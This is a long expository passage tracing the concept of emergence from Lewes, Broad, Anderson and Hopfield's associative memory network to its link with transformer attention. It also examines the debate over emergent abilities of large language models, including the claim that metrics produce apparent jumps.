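Hopfield's limit came from small simulations and a rough calculation. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated it for an infinitely large network. They used methods from the theory of spin glasses, alloys in which some pairs of atoms have lower energy when their spins point the same way and other pairs when they point in opposite ways. Their equations include an order parameter that Samuel Edwards and Philip Anderson had introduced in 1975. Anderson's research on magnets, rather than his 1972 essay, therefore helped explain Hopfield's network.

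The order parameter that measures recall is the overlap m, the average of ξᵢsᵢ over all the units. It is 1 when the network is exactly in the stored pattern and 0 when the two are unrelated. In the four-unit example, m rises from 0.5 to 1. Let α be the number of stored patterns divided by the number of units. If the updates contain no random noise, the equations that Amit and colleagues derived reduce to

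erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²) = √(2α), with m = erf(x).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. As x increases from 0, the left side of the equation rises to a maximum of about 0.525, near x = 1.51, and then falls. When √(2α) is below that maximum, the equation has two solutions, and the larger one describes stable recall. As α grows, the two solutions approach each other and meet when α is about 0.138. Above that value, no solution has any recall.

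| Memories per unit, α | Overlap, m | Wrong units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99999 | about 4 in a million |
| 0.10 | 0.998 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.138 | 0.967 | about 16 in 1,000 |
| above 0.138 | 0 | about half |

Recall is therefore still nearly perfect just before it disappears, when m drops from 0.967 to 0. In the previous section's magnet, m instead shrinks continuously to zero as the temperature rises to Tc. The drop in recall is a phase transition whose control parameter is the number of memories per unit, and it is perfectly sharp only in an infinite network.

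Amit and colleagues also resolved an apparent contradiction. Other researchers had proved that the original patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, or about 540 for 10,000 units. The higher limit of about 1,380 patterns is also correct, because it allows a few wrong units.

Amit and colleagues' calculation of 0.138 assumes a symmetry that they knew must fail when there is no noise, and they expected the true limit to be slightly higher. They saw their result as agreeing with Hopfield's estimate of 0.15, but the closeness is partly coincidence, because they used units of +1 and −1, which by Hopfield's own account can store twice as many patterns at a given accuracy as his on-off units.

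They also explained the meaningless states as spin-glass states, which have no appreciable overlap with any stored pattern. When α is between about 0.051 and 0.138, these states have lower energy than the memories. Recall still works because an energy barrier that grows with the size of the network surrounds each memory, so a network that starts near a memory stays there.

### Which parts are emergent?

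Recall in Hopfield's network can be called emergent, but it would be odd to say the same of the stored patterns, since somebody writes them into the connections by a rule. Under the update rule, each unit only matches the sign of its input. The rule does not refer to memories or errors, but corrections to single units together restore a whole pattern.

Recall of a single stored pattern is unsurprising, because the storage rule is designed to make patterns stable. The energy in this case is −½(N²m² − N), which is lowest when the network matches the pattern or its mirror image. The abrupt limit and the meaningless states are less obvious, and nobody designed them.

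Familiarity is an even better example of a collective property. Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, far beyond its limit, and none was stable. But he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one by starting the network in that pattern and counting how many units soon changed, because new patterns changed faster. This difference shows up only in an average over many units, not in any single one.

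According to Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, recall in this model is emergent in the same sense as magnetism. This is right if emergence requires higher-level laws, because the single number α predicts m without any details of the individual patterns or connections, as long as the patterns are random and the network is large. Recall is also not additive, in a sense Lewes would have recognised. Hopfield contrasted his network with earlier linear ones, which respond to a mixture of 60 percent of one stimulus and 40 percent of another with the same mixture of the two responses, a clear example of a resultant. Given the same mixture, his own network will most probably produce only the response to the first stimulus.

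Recall is not emergent in Lewes's 1875 sense, because Hopfield's proof and the later theory explain it in terms of the units. It is not emergent in Broad's sense either, because his archangel could deduce it. The update rule and the connections determine everything except the random order of updates. Under Bedau's definition, the average quality of recall is not emergent, since it follows from a short calculation. But one may have to simulate a crowded network to find out where it will go from a particular start, which would make that behavior emergent.

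The transition also shows that an abrupt change can be predictable. Suppose we want to store 100 random patterns and can choose the size of the network. According to the theory, the network needs about 725 units. Well below that size it recalls almost nothing, and well above that size it recalls the patterns almost perfectly. The change in between is somewhat blurred because the network is finite. Someone who had tested only networks of 100 to 500 units might not expect the improvement, but anyone who knew the theory could predict it without running a network.

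### Predecessors and brains

Hopfield called his question old, and cited Shun-ichi Amari and William Little among those who had worked on it. Amari had published a neural theory of association and concept formation in 1977. Little and his collaborators had studied collective behaviour in networks of on-off neurons since 1974, but their neurons updated in step and the timing of the pulses was central to their model. Hopfield thought the formal similarity to his own model was limited. At a 1973 Nobel symposium on collective phenomena, where Anderson lectured and Hopfield spoke about haemoglobin, Cooper had discussed storing memories in connections. Bialek thinks Hopfield made progress by taking a step backward, to symmetric connections, which made it possible to picture recall as motion downhill on an energy landscape.

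Hopfield got the idea of emergence from the study of phase transitions. In Europhysics News' *Nobel Prize 2024* (2024), the physicist Marc Mézard writes that the idea originated there, but Lewes and Broad had written about emergence several decades earlier, without any theory of phase transitions in mind. Mézard explains that a magnet's direction can store one bit of information, and that the bit survives even if some of the spins disappear. Spin glasses have many stable states, so they could store more, and Hopfield's contribution was to design those states.

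Because the model can be solved, it shows how simple units can collectively produce a memory, but it cannot show that brains work this way. Hopfield assumed that other parts of the nervous system had already coded the inputs suitably, and he used random patterns to represent efficiently coded information. Real experiences resemble one another much more than random patterns do, and similar memories tended to merge in his simulations.

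Mézard believes that four decades of computational neuroscience have borne out Hopfield's prediction that similar effects would persist when more biological detail was added. One of the best pieces of evidence from real brains comes from flies. Bialek describes a group of neurons in the central complex, a region of the fly's brain, that seem to have the dynamics of a ring attractor, in which the stable states form a continuous circle. The neurons are also arranged in a ring. This supports the general idea that brains use stable states of whole networks, but it doesn't confirm the 1982 model in particular, because a ring attractor holds a continuous quantity, such as a direction, rather than separate memories.

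### From dense memories to attention

A limit of 0.138 N is low for a network with about N²/2 different connections. More than thirty years later, Hopfield returned to the problem with the physicist Dmitry Krotov. Apart from a constant, the original energy is −½ times the sum, over all stored patterns, of the square of Nm, where m is the overlap with that pattern. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with functions that rise more steeply:

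E = −Σ F(Nm).

This helps because a close match then outweighs more unrelated patterns. If the state of 100 units matches one pattern in 90 places, Nm is 90 − 10 = 80 for that pattern and typically about 10 or −10 for an unrelated one. The matching pattern contributes as much to the energy as 64 unrelated patterns together with squares, and as much as about 1,400 with fourth powers. If F(x) = xⁿ, the number of patterns the network can store grows as N^(n−1).

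Demircigil and colleagues, in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017), proved that with F(x) = eˣ the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with N. At most about 2^(N/2) patterns can all be stable, but a network storing that many can no longer correct errors. A network that must correct a fixed share of wrong units can store fewer patterns, though the number still grows exponentially.

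Steeper functions require interactions among several neurons at once, which are hard to build from biological synapses. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), Krotov and Hopfield derived such interactions from ordinary connections between pairs of neurons by adding hidden neurons. According to *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026), the number of patterns the earlier network could store grew at most linearly with the number of hidden neurons, while a new design can store exponentially many.

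The link to language models comes from a version with continuous values. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the state ξ be a list of d ordinary numbers, placed the stored patterns in the columns of a matrix X, and derived the update

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ).

The update first multiplies the state by Xᵀ, which measures how similar the state is to each stored pattern. The softmax function then turns these similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the most similar pattern. Finally, multiplying the weights by X gives the weighted average of the patterns. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the most similar pattern.

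Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.8, 0.2). If β is 5, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so one update gives (0.95, 0.05), and further updates bring the state to about (0.99, 0.01). The network has recalled the first pattern almost exactly. If β is 0.71, the first update gives (0.60, 0.40), and further updates lead to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns, so the network recalls neither.

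Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use almost the same formula to draw on other parts of a text. In an operation known as attention, the model computes a query q for the token it is processing, and a key and a value for each token it can consult. It then calculates

softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of K are the keys and the rows of V are the values. If the query is the state, the keys and the values are both the stored patterns, and β = 1/√d, this is exactly the update that Ramsauer and colleagues derived.

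Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern that differs sufficiently from the others, which suits transformers because they apply each layer only once. They also found that, in the transformers they examined, attention in the early layers mostly averaged over all the tokens, while attention in later layers averaged over smaller groups.

But attention computes its stored patterns from the text the model is currently reading, whereas Hopfield's network holds them in its connections. The equivalence therefore describes how a model looks things up in its prompt. It doesn't explain how facts from the training text get into the parameters, or how the model learns which queries and keys to compute.

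### What researchers have made of the link

*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that the modern Hopfield update matches attention exactly if there is a single attention head and no learned matrices transform the patterns. Real transformers have many heads and learn separate matrices for queries, keys and values. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a tutorial, adds that when values differ from keys, the output is still a kind of memory lookup but may not be a step towards a resting state of the energy. Transformers also pass the text through a fixed series of different layers, and do not usually repeat one update until it settles. The tutorial accepts that the statement "attention is a modern Hopfield update" can be precise, but rejects the claim that a transformer is the 1982 network.

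Some researchers use the link between Hopfield networks and transformers to design new models. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary attention as a limiting case in which some of the Hopfield network's variables adjust so fast that they can be left out, and proposes an attention layer that restores them. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets both attention and the other main part of a transformer layer as steps that lower a suitably defined energy, and reports improvements in modelling text. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes the energy transformer, which Krotov and colleagues designed around an energy landscape from the start. Better performance from such models would show that the mathematics is useful for designing models,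 but not that existing language models owe their abilities to the mechanism Hopfield studied.

According to the same article, Krotov and colleagues argue that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are a kind of modern Hopfield network. As such a network stores more data, its energy landscape becomes so rugged that the network is more likely to settle on an invented memory, one that matches no stored pattern, than on a real one. Invented memories were a fault in the 1982 network, but they are useful in an image generator, which is meant to produce new images.

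It is unclear how far the 1982 results extend to trained networks. Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to strong connections running backwards as well as forwards, and contrasted his model with the perceptron, an earlier network in which signals run mainly forwards. Within one pass through a transformer, signals run only forwards. Training sets the connections by reducing prediction errors, not by Hopfield's rule, and nothing guarantees that the trained network has an energy that always falls. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) accepts the equivalence between an update and an attention layer, but treats the resemblance to memory in the brain as only a functional analogy and finds no biological basis for the way such a layer learns. Bialek, who admires Hopfield's work, writes that large language models are "very far" from the Hopfield model.

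### Hopfield's own later view

Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work on neural networks built on his. He titled his Stockholm lecture that December *Physics is a point of view* (2024). An earlier essay of his, quoted in the blog post *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024), explains the phrase. For Hopfield, physics was a conviction rather than a subject matter, namely that one can take anything apart, find out how its constituents are related and so understand quantitatively how it behaves. This view is hard to reconcile with Alexander's "natural piety" towards emergent qualities.

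In the text of his lecture slides, Hopfield mentions his 1974 paper on how cells correct errors in chemical reactions, which led him to think about the functions of whole networks of reactions instead of the structure of single molecules. He does not mention the 1982 network or artificial intelligence. At the end, he calls the question of how mind emerges from brain the deepest one "posed by our humanity". He had used almost the same words in a 2018 essay, and in neither place did he claim to have answered the question.

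On the day of the Nobel announcement, Hopfield compared the position of artificial intelligence with that of gene editing decades earlier, when he and other scientists helped to set ethical limits (*Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics*, Princeton University, 2024). CGTN (2024) quotes his worry that people may not know a system's collective properties once all the interactions are present, and so cannot tell whether something "spontaneous but unwanted" is hidden in it. His example was ice-nine, the crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes the world's oceans. He had found unwanted collective states in his own network too, by running it. They appeared in about a tenth of the runs from random starts.

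## How the older definitions entered writing about language models

Most researchers who call an ability of a language model "emergent" follow a usage that took shape between August 2021 and June 2022. It began with a definition that has little to do with size. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues wrote that emergence means a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They saw this as a reason for both scientific excitement and anxiety about unexpected consequences, and Hopfield voiced a similar worry in 2024.

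"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" described the history of artificial intelligence as a steady growth in what systems learn without being told. Programmers once wrote out how to solve each task, but in machine learning an algorithm works this out from examples. In deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, the network also learns which features of the data to use. Foundation models add in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a prompt. The paper's example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It described GPT-3's in-context learning as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

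The contrast here is between what arises by itself and what somebody plans. Hopfield drew the same contrast in 1982 when he noted that evolution has no plan. But it isn't a contrast between a whole and its parts, so the definition covers effects that Lewes would have called resultants. Suppose a program fits a line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is

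(2 + 8 + 18)/14 = 2.

The program induces this slope from data, and nobody constructs it, yet anyone can see what each point contributes.

### Steinhardt and "More Is Different"

Two months later, Steinhardt (2021) replied on the website of the same Stanford research centre with *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. He objected that Bommasani and colleagues had really defined a self-organizing system. He took emergence to be the idea that qualitative changes in behaviour "arise from varying a quantitative parameter", and added Anderson's title, "More Is Different", in brackets. One of his examples was ice melting as the temperature rises. The number of water molecules stays the same, so "more" did not yet have to mean more parts. He also thought that emergent behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold.

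In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022), Steinhardt named Anderson as his source and narrowed the parameter to scale. His examples included uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction once enough of it is packed together, and the division of labour, which develops gradually as communities grow. He counted both as emergence but kept "phase transition" for sharp changes like the one in uranium. In a later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, he described emergent properties as "by nature discontinuous", which would exclude the division of labour. He also proposed a way to partly predict them, by looking for capabilities that existing models lack and that would lower the training loss.

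In *Appendix*, a companion to the January post, Steinhardt credited Anderson with first articulating the idea that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different phenomena. Anderson himself credited the idea to Marx near the end of *More Is Different*. Steinhardt's definition has a basis in that essay, which describes a shift from quantitative to qualitative differences. But the definition omits broken symmetry, Anderson's theory of how the shift happens.

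In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described sudden abilities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* without citing Anderson or Hopfield. They called the pattern "abrupt, specific capability scaling" and wanted to explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its ability at a particular task jumps. They compared the tasks to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. For example, if the scores on 100 tasks each jump from 0 to 100 percent at a different model size, the average score rises by only one percentage point at each jump. From their own experience, they judged that such jumps happen in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

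### The definition by Wei and colleagues

The definition that most later writers use appeared in June 2022 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues. They began with a general definition, that emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They adapted it from Steinhardt's January post and described it as rooted in Anderson's essay. Their narrower definition for language models counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it but it is "present in larger models". According to McKenzie, the paper received more than 5,500 citations within four years.

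As CSET points out, the narrower definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper by Wei and colleagues relies on both. By that definition alone, a professional basketball player's skills would be emergent, because the player lacked them at age five. Wei and colleagues add suddenness when they describe the scaling curve, in which performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random.

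"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from those models. This does not follow. Suppose that models of increasing size score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent on a test, and that we say a model has the ability if it scores at least 60 percent. None of these models has the ability, but the trend in their scores suggests that the next one probably will.

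Wei and colleagues also suggest that some abilities may emerge because a problem that takes a certain number of successive steps requires a network with at least about that many layers. If so, someone who knew how many steps a problem takes could predict which models are too shallow to solve it, even if extrapolating those models' scores would not predict the ability. Emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense is relative to a method, extrapolating scores, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim treated it as relative to a theory.

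Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on which family of models is compared. Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, did better than chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both are more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues accept that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and mention better training data and differences in design as possible reasons for PaLM's results. Their definition therefore works best for models that differ only in scale.

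Wei and colleagues call the change a phase transition, citing a 1987 paper on artificial intelligence by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg rather than Anderson. In their sense, a phase transition is a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Physicists do not require a phase transition to be surprising. For example, the theory of Hopfield's network predicts where recall will fail. Wei and colleagues plot measured scores against training compute, which makes the comparison with phase transitions concrete. McKenzie thinks they made it "concrete and rigorous", but "rigorous" is too generous, because they have no theory of how the scores should change near the threshold and do not identify a limit in which the change would become perfectly sharp.

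### What the citations show

The link to Anderson is stronger in one respect than the short formula suggests, because both papers reject simple extrapolation from small systems to large ones. Anderson wrote that we cannot understand large aggregates of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. But Anderson was concerned with understanding rather than prediction, and had an explanation of why extrapolation fails. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do, and they did not argue, as Anderson did, that the larger system needs new laws.

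Wei and colleagues do not cite Lewes, Broad or Hopfield. For the general idea of emergence, they cite a study of materials, a paper on computing, one on economics and a philosophical collection that Timothy O'Connor co-edited. Older ideas could have reached them indirectly through works like these. The citations establish a direct line from Anderson through Steinhardt to Wei and colleagues.

Citations cannot show that a borrowed word fits its new subject. Chemists took the word "atom" from a Greek term for something that cannot be cut, but physicists later split the atom. Ganguli and colleagues did not cite Anderson, but his argument could still apply to the jumps they described, depending on how language models work.

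### Four senses in current use

Writers on language models now use "emergent" in at least four senses.

- **A sudden jump with scale.** This is the sense of Wei and colleagues, and it has spread to policy writing. Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) defines a system's behaviour as emergent if a significant new capability develops suddenly after a small, gradual change, and gives boiling water as an example.
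- **An ability nobody trained for.** Krakauer and colleagues found researchers using the word in this way for numerical understanding, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning.
- **In-context learning.** Some writers simply equate emergent abilities with what a model can do from instructions or examples in its prompt.
- **An internal model of the world.** The usual example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and, in the process, formed an internal representation of the board.

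An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. The Othello network formed a representation of the board without being trained to, but nobody made the network larger to get it, so there was no jump with scale. Instruction following is the opposite case. Developers explicitly train models for it, on many tasks phrased as instructions, but Wei and colleagues list it as emergent because in one study this training helped only the larger models. They also use the second sense when they call some tasks unpredictable because developers do not explicitly include them in training.

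The second sense is ambiguous. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) count four definitions of emergence in research on language models and point out that "not trained for" can mean two things. One is that the training text contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Showing this would require knowing what was in the text, which companies often keep secret, and having a method for tracing outputs back to it. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no such method and no evidence of emergent properties in this sense. The definition is also imprecise. A correct proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training text, but proofs with similar steps probably were, and it isn't obvious how similar they must be to count as a source for the ability.

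"Not trained for" may instead mean only that the developers did not know the relevant text was in the training data. Early versions of ChatGPT could produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, and the web contains many records of chess games. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if such abilities count as emergent, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. They also found researchers using "emergent" for whatever a model learns from its training data, which is nearly the opposite of an ability it was not trained for. They suggest calling these properties "learned".

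Bommasani and colleagues gave in-context learning as an example of an emergent property, while other researchers use it to explain emergent abilities away. They argue that larger models are predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt, and that further training makes them better at following instructions. This explanation replaces many puzzling abilities with one or two general ones, but the puzzle remains if in-context learning itself appeared unexpectedly with scale.

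### When everything a network learns is emergent

In CSET's broader sense of the word, every ability of a neural network is emergent. CSET usefully contrasts such a network with a car, whose parts engineers can study and replace one at a time. But because this sense covers everything a network learns, it does not distinguish the surprising abilities from the rest. Lewes had the same difficulty when he concluded that, strictly speaking, every real effect is an emergent. The popular version of the idea is stronger. CSET quotes a voiceover from the television programme *60 Minutes* saying that some systems were "teaching themselves skills", and notes that no scientific definition of emergence included this.

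Rogers and Luccioni reach a similar conclusion from philosophy, where a whole is emergent if it depends on its parts but is distinct from them. They think this notion fits language models, because nobody can yet explain what the models encode in terms of their weights (the parameters on the connections). But they add that it also fits most other deep networks, including a simple one that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Because this kind of emergence depends on what people can currently explain, it is very close to Lewes's 1875 sense, and the models would no longer count as emergent if someone explained their weights well enough.

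In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that abilities arise in language models by the same general principles as emergent phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, through the cooperation of many simple parts. He calls emergent phenomena "brute empirical facts", which recalls Alexander's natural piety. Yet he accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, and he describes predicting its abilities as practically impossible, which is a weaker claim than Broad's.

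Havlík bases part of his case on networks' extreme sensitivity to how training starts. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing entirely new starting weights. This is a good reason to think that nobody can predict the exact weights a training run will produce, but the network's abilities may still be predictable, because many different sets of weights may produce the same ability. Similarly, weather is very sensitive to small disturbances, yet we can reliably predict that July in Europe will be warmer than January.

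### Checking the survey's readings

The survey by Berti and colleagues presents the older definitions as background to the current one. The date it gives for Lewes and the sentence about stages it attributes to him have already proved unreliable. Its interpretations of Anderson and Hopfield also need checking.

Berti and colleagues suggest that, for language models, we can regard Anderson's levels of complexity as orders of magnitude of parameters and training compute. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, or just over two orders of magnitude, so by this rule it is two levels higher. If we count doublings instead, it is nearly seven levels higher, and nothing about the models makes one count more correct than the other. Anderson's levels do not depend on such a choice. Cell biologists study cells, which divide and have membranes, using different concepts from those molecular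 biologists need. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2, with more of the same components, and its size alone does not give it new entities or laws.

One defense of the comparison is that most of Anderson's own evidence was about scale. A large crystal has a rigidity that a few atoms lack, and a large model might likewise develop an internal organization that a small one lacks. But the new level would then be that organization, and someone would have to look inside the network to find it, because counting parameters cannot reveal it.

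They also write that Anderson's definition "holds true in the LLM era", especially for models with more and more parameters. Their only support at that point is that companies keep building larger models, which doesn't show that larger models are qualitatively different. Later they correctly note that an abrupt scaling curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, so a list of abilities that appear suddenly cannot confirm his claim.

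The claim about Hopfield is the least plausible. Berti and colleagues say that his observations "encompass all the computational tasks LLMs can perform". In the sentence they quote, Hopfield says only that useful computational properties can emerge in systems with many simple, equivalent components, and he demonstrated this only for memory and a few related abilities. It does not follow that every computation a language model performs arises collectively.

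The survey credits Wei and colleagues with adding two things to the definitions of Anderson and Hopfield, unpredictability and the size of the improvement. The size requirement was new, since neither Anderson nor Hopfield required a measured rise from near random to well above it. Unpredictability is much older. Anderson denied that people could construct the universe from its laws, and Lewes had already asked who could have discerned nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen. On this point, Wei and colleagues changed only the basis for the prediction. The survey also lists Ganguli and colleagues among those who use the definition by Wei and colleagues, although Ganguli and colleagues published their paper four months before that definition appeared.

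Krakauer and colleagues complain that almost all writers on language models have lost Anderson's basic argument, and they cite an earlier version of this survey as an example. They read "different" in Anderson's title as referring to new large-scale variables and rules that make the small-scale details unnecessary for prediction. Berti and colleagues have since adopted this view as their standard. It is closer to Anderson's essay than the formula about quantity and quality, because it keeps his demand for new laws and concepts. It is still an interpretation, since Anderson did not write about coarse-graining or effective theories in 1972.

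### The definitions side by side

The table compares the definitions by the five claims that a definition of emergence may include.

| Claim | Lewes (1875) | Broad (1925) | Anderson (1972) | Hopfield (1982) | Wei and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-additivity | Yes, though tracing matters more | Not the test | Mentioned, not the main point | A feature of his network | No |
| Novelty | Effects unlike their causes | Properties peculiar to one kind of whole | Entirely new properties at each level | Abilities that single units lack | Abilities that smaller models lack |
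| Unpredictability | Nobody can trace the effect yet | Nobody could deduce it, even in theory | People cannot construct it from the laws in practice | Not required | Nobody can extrapolate it from smaller models |
| Abruptness | No | No | In some examples | Not required | Yes, on the scaling curve |
| Higher-level laws | No | Yes, and irreducible | Yes, each level needs its own | Partly, in properties that survive changes of detail | No |

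Wei and colleagues kept novelty and unpredictability, but they compared a model with smaller models instead of with its parts. A smaller model is not part of a larger one in the way that hydrogen is part of water. They dropped non-additivity and made abruptness more important than it was in any of the older definitions. They also left out higher-level laws, although Anderson, whose essay is their main link to the older literature, thought that each level requires new laws.

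These differences count against Berti and colleagues' claim that the definitions disagree mostly about where to look for emergence. Suppose that a large model can solve a type of riddle that smaller models of the same design cannot, and that nobody could have predicted this from the smaller models' scores. Researchers later trace, step by step, how the large model's weights produce its answers. Wei and colleagues would call the ability emergent before and after this discovery. Lewes would call it emergent only until the researchers succeeded, and Broad never would, since his archangel could have worked out the answers from the weights. The three definitions therefore disagree about the same ability in the same network. Anderson would also ask whether understanding the large model requires laws or concepts that the smaller ones do not.

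## Evidence from the scores of smaller and larger models

Researchers need only the test scores of models of different sizes to tell whether an ability is emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. The most cited scores come from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested each model on 2,000 additions of numbers with up to three digits, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with 50.

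| Parameters | Right with no examples (%) | Right with 50 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 1.40 | 8.40 |
| 175 billion | 34.2 | 80.4 |

The familiar figures of 1, 8 and 80 percent are therefore accurate apart from rounding, though the smallest of the three models had 6.7 billion parameters, not 6 billion. The full table also shows some progress before the jump. Always answering 999 would get about 0.1 percent of the sums right. Given 50 examples, the model with 6.7 billion parameters did nine times as well, but its score is hard to tell from zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100 percent.

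### The 137 abilities

Wei and colleagues collected scores of this kind from earlier papers. They compared GPT-3 with Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a family of models from Anthropic. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3's score rose clearly above zero at a training compute of about 2 × 10²² operations, but LaMDA's did so only at about 10²³.

The best example of a failed prediction in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" involves Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be the model's design or the way they trained it. PaLM, which has the same basic design, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough.

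The often-quoted total of 137 emergent abilities comes from Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, not from that paper, although Berti and colleagues credit it to Wei and colleagues. The list has 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, and 51 topics from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Seven more tasks come from individual papers. The other 12 entries are prompting or training methods that help only larger models, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering.

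The total depends heavily on how one counts. Forty-four of the MMLU topics are on the list because Chinchilla did well on them with 70 billion parameters but not with 7 billion. Nobody had trained a Chinchilla of intermediate size, and the larger model used about 66 times as much compute. These 44 entries rest on a single comparison between two models and may have a single cause, such as learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Gopher has a similar gap, between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so neither family shows how steep the rise was.

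Two of the paper's authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and agreed on which were emergent. They did this because any rule for what counts as "near-random" would also have required judgement. They expected most of the emergent tasks to involve reasoning, but found no clear pattern by type of task.

### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

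| p | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes one fewer error per answer on average, and the same happens when p rises from 0.7 to 0.9. But the share of answers that are entirely correct rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and by 42 in the second. A researcher who counts only entirely correct answers will see little progress and then a lot, even though the model has improved steadily.

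Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with the scaling laws for loss. If the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows, then so does the chance of an error, because p = e^(−loss). For an answer of L tokens,

accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × loss).

Accuracy rises later and more steeply for longer answers. Small tests make the effect worse. If p is 0.3, the model gets about one five-token answer in 400 entirely right, so its score on a 100-question test will most likely be zero.

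The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. It also doesn't fully straighten the curve for three-digit addition. If we treat each answer as three digits and take the cube root of GPT-3's scores with 50 examples, the implied chance of getting a digit right is 0.11 for the smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. That chance rises by about 0.09 while the model grows 54-fold, then by 0.23 when its size next doubles. The calculation is crude, because many of the answers have four digits and GPT-3 often handles several digits as one token. Still, it suggests that the curve has a real bend, which the scoring rule exaggerated.

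Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They found that LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. On the three tasks where models had to write an answer, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where the scores rose sharply. They concluded that the metric was at best part of the explanation, because the jumps persisted under metrics that give partial credit and also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong.

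Both arguments are weaker than they look. One of the partial-credit metrics was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because it looks for matching sequences of four words. Multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49, and scores 1 if that probability is 0.51.

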